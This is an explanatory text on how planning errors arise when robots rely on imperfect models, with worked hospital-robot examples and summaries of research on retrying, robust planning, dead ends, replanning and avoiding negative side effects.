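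The designer therefore needs a new log, though the old one is still useful as a list of known types. After 100 disturbances in the new hospital, the designer can count the types that appear exactly once in the new log and never in the old one. If there are six, the chance that the next disturbance is of a type in neither log is about 6%. The designer also needs a new log for the old hospital after building work, or if the robot starts using a different route.

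## Which design errors follow from a wrong view of disturbances, and how are they avoided?

A long log of disturbances helps little if the designer misunderstands how they behave. A designer who treats a closed door as a chance failure will let the robot keep trying it. Other mistakes come from believing that errors in the model cancel out, that the robot can always recover, that the model still holds after a surprise, or that a plan does no harm as long as it reaches its goal. Designers can avoid all of these mistakes, but doing so takes more time or computation, or reduces performance.

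### Retrying a failure that persists

A hospital robot that keeps retrying at B fails to arrive in 20% of runs, because a closed door stays closed. The designer can instead program it to turn back after one failed attempt and take the long route through D and E. When the door is closed, the trip then takes 12 minutes: 2 to reach B, 2 for the failed attempt, 2 to return to A and 6 for the long route. If a sensor shows that the door is closed as soon as the robot reaches B, the robot can skip the failed attempt and arrive after 10 minutes.

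| Design | Door open | Door closed | Average | Arrives within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep retrying at B | 4 min | Never | None | 80% |
| Try once, then detour | 4 min | 12 min | 5.6 min | 80% |
| Check the door from B, then detour | 4 min | 10 min | 5.2 min | 100% |
| Always go through D and E | 6 min | 6 min | 6 min | 100% |

If the door is closed in a share p of runs, trying once takes 4 + 8p minutes on average. This equals the 6 minutes of the long route when p is 25%, so at 20% trying once is 0.4 minutes faster on average. But if the sample has to arrive within 10 minutes, the long route is better even at 20%, because it never misses the deadline. Using the sensor also meets the deadline and has the lowest average time, but it leaves no time to spare when the door is closed, so a single slow corridor would make the robot late.

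The right number of attempts depends on how likely the next one is to succeed. From B, the detour takes 8 minutes. Another attempt takes 2 minutes and saves 8 if it works, so it reduces the average time only if its chance of success is above 2/8, or 25%. In the model without the door, every attempt has an 80% chance, so the robot should always try again. If the wheels also slip on 5% of attempts, the true chance after one failure is only 16%, so the robot should turn back.

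If the wheels slip on 30% of attempts, a failure is weaker evidence of a closed door. A second attempt then has a 38% chance of success and is worth making. After two failures the chance drops to 19%, so the robot should turn back. To follow this rule, the robot has to count its failures, which adds states to the model. The designer also needs to know how often each cause of failure occurs.

### Optimising to the edge of the model

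Suppose ten routes all take exactly 6 minutes, but the model's predictions contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a minute. The errors roughly cancel out across the ten routes, but the planner picks the route with the shortest predicted time, and on average that prediction is 0.77 minutes too short. With 100 such routes the average shortfall is 1.25 minutes, and with 1,000 it is 1.62. A more thorough search therefore makes the shortfall larger, because the planner picks the lowest of more predictions.

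Constraints in the model cause a similar problem. If a planner has to fit as many tasks as possible into a shift, the best plan in the model ends just before the shift does, so a small delay is enough to make it overrun.

Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, tested what happens when a planner assumes better odds than it actually faces. They used the Gambler's Problem, in which a player has to turn a starting sum into a target sum through a series of bets, each with the same probability of winning. Their planner used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions in the model and explores the most promising ones further. It planned with one probability of winning, and they then ran its strategy with others.

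When the chance of winning in the model was 50% or more, the standard planner placed a single large bet, which did badly if the true chance was lower. The robust versions rated each action by how well it would do under the worst probabilities within a set distance of the model's. They placed several smaller bets, and their success rates varied less.

A small version of the game shows when smaller bets help. Suppose the player has 2 coins and needs 4, each bet wins with probability p, and a winning bet pays the amount staked. A single bet of 2 coins succeeds with probability p. If the player bets 1 coin at a time, then after two bets the player has 4 coins, has none, or is back at 2 and starts again. The chance of reaching 4 is therefore p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

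| True chance of winning a bet | One bet of 2 coins | Bets of 1 coin |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% |

Smaller bets are better when the odds favour the player and worse when they don't. In this version, the single large bet is a poor strategy even if the model is right. If the same is true of the game Dam and colleagues used, their standard planner failed partly because its search missed a better strategy, not only because it used the wrong odds. Betting cautiously also doesn't guarantee robustness, since a player who fears odds below 50% should make the single large bet.

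Their results on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent can slip into holes, raise the same doubt. When the model's slip probability of 30% was correct, the standard planner reached the goal in 10% of runs, while two of the three robust versions reached it in 35% and 32%. If the standard planner had found the best plan for its correct model, a robust planner could hardly have beaten it by this much, so the comparison can't show how much performance is lost by planning robustly when the model is right. Dam and colleagues call their approach overly conservative, and Buffet and Aberdeen's skyscraper example has already shown that robust planning can give considerably worse results when the estimates are correct.

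Margins are a simpler remedy, and how much time they waste depends on where the designer puts them. In *Robust Planning with Imperfect Models*, Knight, Rabideau and colleagues describe a task that takes 10 minutes on average but can take anywhere from 5 to 15. They point out that many planners that allow for uncertainty would have to reserve 15 minutes for every such task, although a human expert planning many of them might use the average.

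Suppose task durations are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 5 to 15 minutes. If the designer allows the maximum of 15 minutes for each task, an 8-hour shift has room for 32 tasks. Allowing the average of 10 minutes makes room for 48, but the plan then has no margin and overruns about half the time. If the designer instead plans 44 tasks at 10 minutes each and keeps the remaining 40 minutes as a shared reserve, the tasks fit into the shift about 98% of the time. This plan includes 12 more tasks than the one with separate margins and is only slightly less reliable.

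The shared reserve works because slow and fast tasks offset each other. If a weak battery makes every task in a shift equally slow, nothing offsets the delay. The 44 tasks then fit only if each takes less than 10.9 minutes, which happens 59% of the time. A designer who wrongly treats delays as independent will therefore choose too small a margin, but always assuming the worst means giving up a third of the work.

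### Entering dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. Replanning doesn't help there, as FF-Replan's failures with exploding blocks showed. A planner can lead a robot into a dead end when the model omits the outcome of a risky action that causes it, because the action then looks like an ordinary shortcut.

To avoid this, Ciolek and colleagues designed multi-tier planning, the method in which a robot in a corridor falls back on weaker models and easier goals after a surprise. The robot can walk one cell at a time or run the full two cells from its base to its destination in one action.

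| Model | Walking | Running | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Always works | Always works | Reach the destination undamaged |
| Intermediate | Works but may scratch the robot | Works but may scratch the robot | Reach the destination unbroken |
| Pessimistic | May scratch the robot and leave it where it is | May break the robot | Be at the base, unbroken |

All three models have the same actions with the same preconditions. Each weaker model allows every outcome that the stronger ones allow, plus others. After a surprise, the robot switches to the most optimistic model that can explain what it has observed.

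To prepare for these switches, the planner needs a policy for each model that reaches the model's goal from every state in which the robot might switch to that model. This rules out running, because running might break the robot, and a broken robot could not meet the pessimistic model's goal. The robot therefore walks even while it is still using a model in which running is harmless.

The method also has to rule out plans that rely on failures. If the planner could assume that every outcome eventually occurs, it might have the robot repeat an action until something goes wrong, so that it can switch to an easier goal. Ciolek and colleagues prevent this by treating the outcomes of the other models as unfair, meaning that a plan must handle them but cannot depend on them occurring.

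The robot must also detect that something has gone wrong before it switches models. If it is already scratched when it starts, a new scratch changes nothing it can observe. As long as it keeps moving forward, it stays with the optimistic model and its goal of arriving undamaged, which it can no longer achieve. The planner correctly reports that this version of the problem has no solution. The designer can make the problem solvable again by removing the condition about scratches from the optimistic goal.

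In 2020, the only available planner that could mix fair and unfair actions took about 600 seconds to solve even this three-cell problem, and the resulting controller had 29 states. The method also has no way to return to a more optimistic model, so a robot that has switched models because of a temporary fault keeps its lower goal after the fault is gone.

A larger drawback is that the method ignores how likely each outcome is. Suppose running saves one minute and breaks the robot once in 10,000 runs, and a repair takes two days. The average loss from breakdowns is about 0.3 minutes per run, so if only the robot's time matters, it should run. Multi-tier planning would still make it walk. Ciolek and colleagues leave out probabilities because these can be difficult or too expensive to obtain. But if the designer adds to the pessimistic model that walking may also break the robot, however rarely,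 the problem has no solution, because the robot can't leave the base without risking a dead end.

*Planning for Murphy's Law* (Musliner and Krebsbach, 1996) had already taken a similar approach with CIRCA, a control system for situations where some failures are unacceptable. CIRCA's planner assumes that its own actions take as long as they can and that dangerous processes develop as fast as they can, and it requires a safe response to every possible outcome of an action. If a choice could lead to a catastrophic state, the planner goes back and tries another. It uses no probabilities, because a designer who has to rule out a failure entirely doesn't need to know how likely it is.

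This argument is good when a failure really is unacceptable, but Musliner and Krebsbach acknowledge that extreme pessimism makes it impossible to plan ahead. Researchers at the University of Michigan were already adding simple probabilities to CIRCA so that it could determine which planned actions were most useful when resources were short.

Too much caution can also stop a machine that is in no danger. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped because seagulls stood in the road and would not move. The cars' rule against hitting obstacles was reasonable, but their model did not include edging forward to startle the birds. The developers later added this to the model, which gave the cars a safe way to continue without removing the rule.

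### Replanning with a model that has already failed

Replanning is attractive because the designer doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. The executor reports the observed state, and the planner starts again from there. CASPER, a planner that Knight and colleagues built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, replans continuously. When a new observation arrives, CASPER works out how it affects the rest of the plan and looks for conflicts, such as two activities that now need the same resource. It then repairs the conflicts one at a time, for example by moving, adding or deleting an activity.

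Revising the old plan is faster than starting from nothing because most of it survives. CASPER also plans only the near future in detail, because later details would often be out of date before the spacecraft needed them. A new plan is useless if it arrives too late, so Knight and colleagues measure a plan's robustness partly by how likely the planner is to respond in the time a disturbance allows.

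The hospital robot example illustrates why Ciolek and colleagues object to replanning with a model that a surprise has proven wrong. After a failed attempt, the robot observes that it is at B and requests a new plan. The model still includes a usable corridor from B to C, so the planner compares 2 minutes for the corridor with 8 for the detour and sends the robot to C again. Replanning here leads to the same action as retrying but takes longer.

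But if the wheels slipped, the model's description of the corridor is still right, and repeating the move is the best next step. The objection therefore applies only when the cause of the surprise will persist into the next attempt.

To handle the closed door, the executor only needs to delete the line that connects B to C from the problem file, and the planner then returns the detour. The designer also has to decide when to restore the line. If the executor restores it after every run, the average trip takes 5.6 minutes. If it never does, the robot takes the 6-minute route on every run after it first finds the door closed. The difference is small here, but if the door were closed in only 1% of runs, the average would be about 4.1 minutes with restoring and 6 minutes without.

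Some surprises require neither a new plan nor a new model. If the hospital robot is following A-D-E-C and a porter carries it from D to E, it can continue with the last move. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) extends the method first used for Shakey to find such cases automatically. Before execution, its program stores, for each step, a set of facts sufficient for the rest of the plan to succeed. After a surprise, a monitor compares the observed state with these sets. If all the facts in one set hold, the robot continues from that step.

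A newer method makes this monitoring work for models with axioms, which are rules that derive some facts from others. In a lift problem, for instance, an axiom can derive which floors the lift can reach. The program has to trace each derived fact back to the basic facts that support it. The fewer basic facts it keeps, the more situations the monitor can recognise.

To test the monitor, Little and Muise simulated plans in eight domains, changed one basic fact at a random step and checked whether the plan could continue. Depending on the domain, the plan recovered in 0.25% to 71.6% of trials on the smallest problem and in 0.19% to 48.3% on the largest. They write that the monitor avoided replanning roughly half the time across all domains, but the average is only 37% for the smallest problems and 19% for the largest. The rate may have been higher for problems of intermediate size.

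The monitor saves computation, but it relies on the same model of actions as the plan. Each test changed a fact but left the effects of the actions as the model describes them. If a closed door blocked the last move of A-B-C, the stored facts for that move would still hold, so the monitor would make the robot try the move again.

A designer can combine the three responses. The robot continues if the stored facts still hold, replans if they don't, and revises the model if the same prediction keeps failing. Revising the model is the hardest step to automate. Knight and colleagues wrote in 2001 that no spacecraft had yet flown with the ability to make large-scale changes to its own models, and that learning models that a planner can use had proved very difficult. The language-model agent in *EMPIRIC* can now write missing mechanisms into its own simulator, but its runs took much longer than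 those of an agent without a simulator.

### Testing only whether the plan reaches its goal

Suppose the corridor from B to C passes a ward, and the robot wakes the patients whenever it drives through at night. If the door is open, every test of A-B-C succeeds, because the goal specifies only the robot's location.

Researchers call such damage a negative side effect, an unwanted effect of an agent's actions in addition to the intended ones. The 2020 survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues gives several examples. A self-driving car can obey every traffic rule and still splash pedestrians by driving fast through a puddle. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house as it kept cleaning. The survey notes that side effects are easier to identify when they prevent the agent from finishing its task, while those that don't affect the task usually go unnoticed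 until somebody uses the system.

If the model contains the relevant facts, a tester can find side effects by comparing the state before and after the plan. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues count every change the plan makes that the goal did not require. This treats all changes alike, so they also propose counting only harm to others. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil in every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. The direct route makes three of the animals' goals unreachable, because a beaver can no longer reach a tree or some wood and a raccoon can no longer reach a fountain. The truck can also clean at most three cells, and when it does so on another route, only one goal is lost.

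Both plans are valid, and a test that checked only whether the truck reached the factory would rate them equally. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar remedy for agents that learn from rewards. It adds a reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, and this reward falls when the agent causes damage. Both methods need a way to decide which future goals or tasks to count, and the truck has to perform extra cleaning actions.

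A larger difficulty is that the model may omit the relevant facts entirely. Klassen and colleagues point out that designers usually write planning models by hand for particular tasks, often without the terms needed to express side effects. The hospital robot's model includes no patients, so comparing the states before and after the trip shows only that the robot has moved. The test model needs to include the people and things along the route, and the designer has to ask the ward staff what the robot disturbs.

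Sometimes people can teach a robot about side effects after deployment. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, use the example of a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug on the way. Their method has three steps:

1. The robot collects feedback on which actions cause harm, from a person or by exploring in a simulator.
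2. A learning program uses the feedback to predict a penalty for each action in each state.
3. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest penalty among those that are not much worse at the original task.

The designer states how much worse than the best plan the robot's plan may be, an amount called the slack. When the robot can avoid the harm completely, the smallest slack that lets it do so is how much worse the best harmless plan is than the best plan overall. For the hospital robot, with the door open, this is 6 − 4 = 2 minutes, or 50% of the shorter trip. If the hospital accepts a slack of only 15%, the robot will still drive past the ward.

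In Saisubramanian and colleagues' tests with boxes and with cars driving through puddles, the necessary slack was typically within 15% of the task's cost. Feedback in the form of penalties for randomly chosen actions reduced the harm considerably after 500 answers. Corrections from a person watching the robot required fewer samples but constant supervision. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contained no information about states the demonstrator never entered.

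This method always puts the task first, so the researchers don't recommend it for harm that threatens safety. It also depends on what the robot's states contain. When the researchers removed the floor type from the model, the robot learned much less well. Pushing the box was then sometimes penalized and sometimes not, even though the state looked the same, and the robot could not learn from more feedback where the rug was. The omitted floor type affects the penalty just as the omitted door affects the robot's moves.

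In that case, a person can change the surroundings, for example by removing the rug, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. The robot shows a person some of its planned routes, and the person picks the change that reduces harm the most after subtracting the cost of making it. The robot then plans again, and the person undoes the change if it makes the task impossible or too slow. This works even if the robot's model has no term for what the robot damages, and it can prevent harm that no route would avoid. The hospital could put soundproof doors on the ward, but it would have to pay for them, and somebody would first have to notice that the robot was waking the patients.
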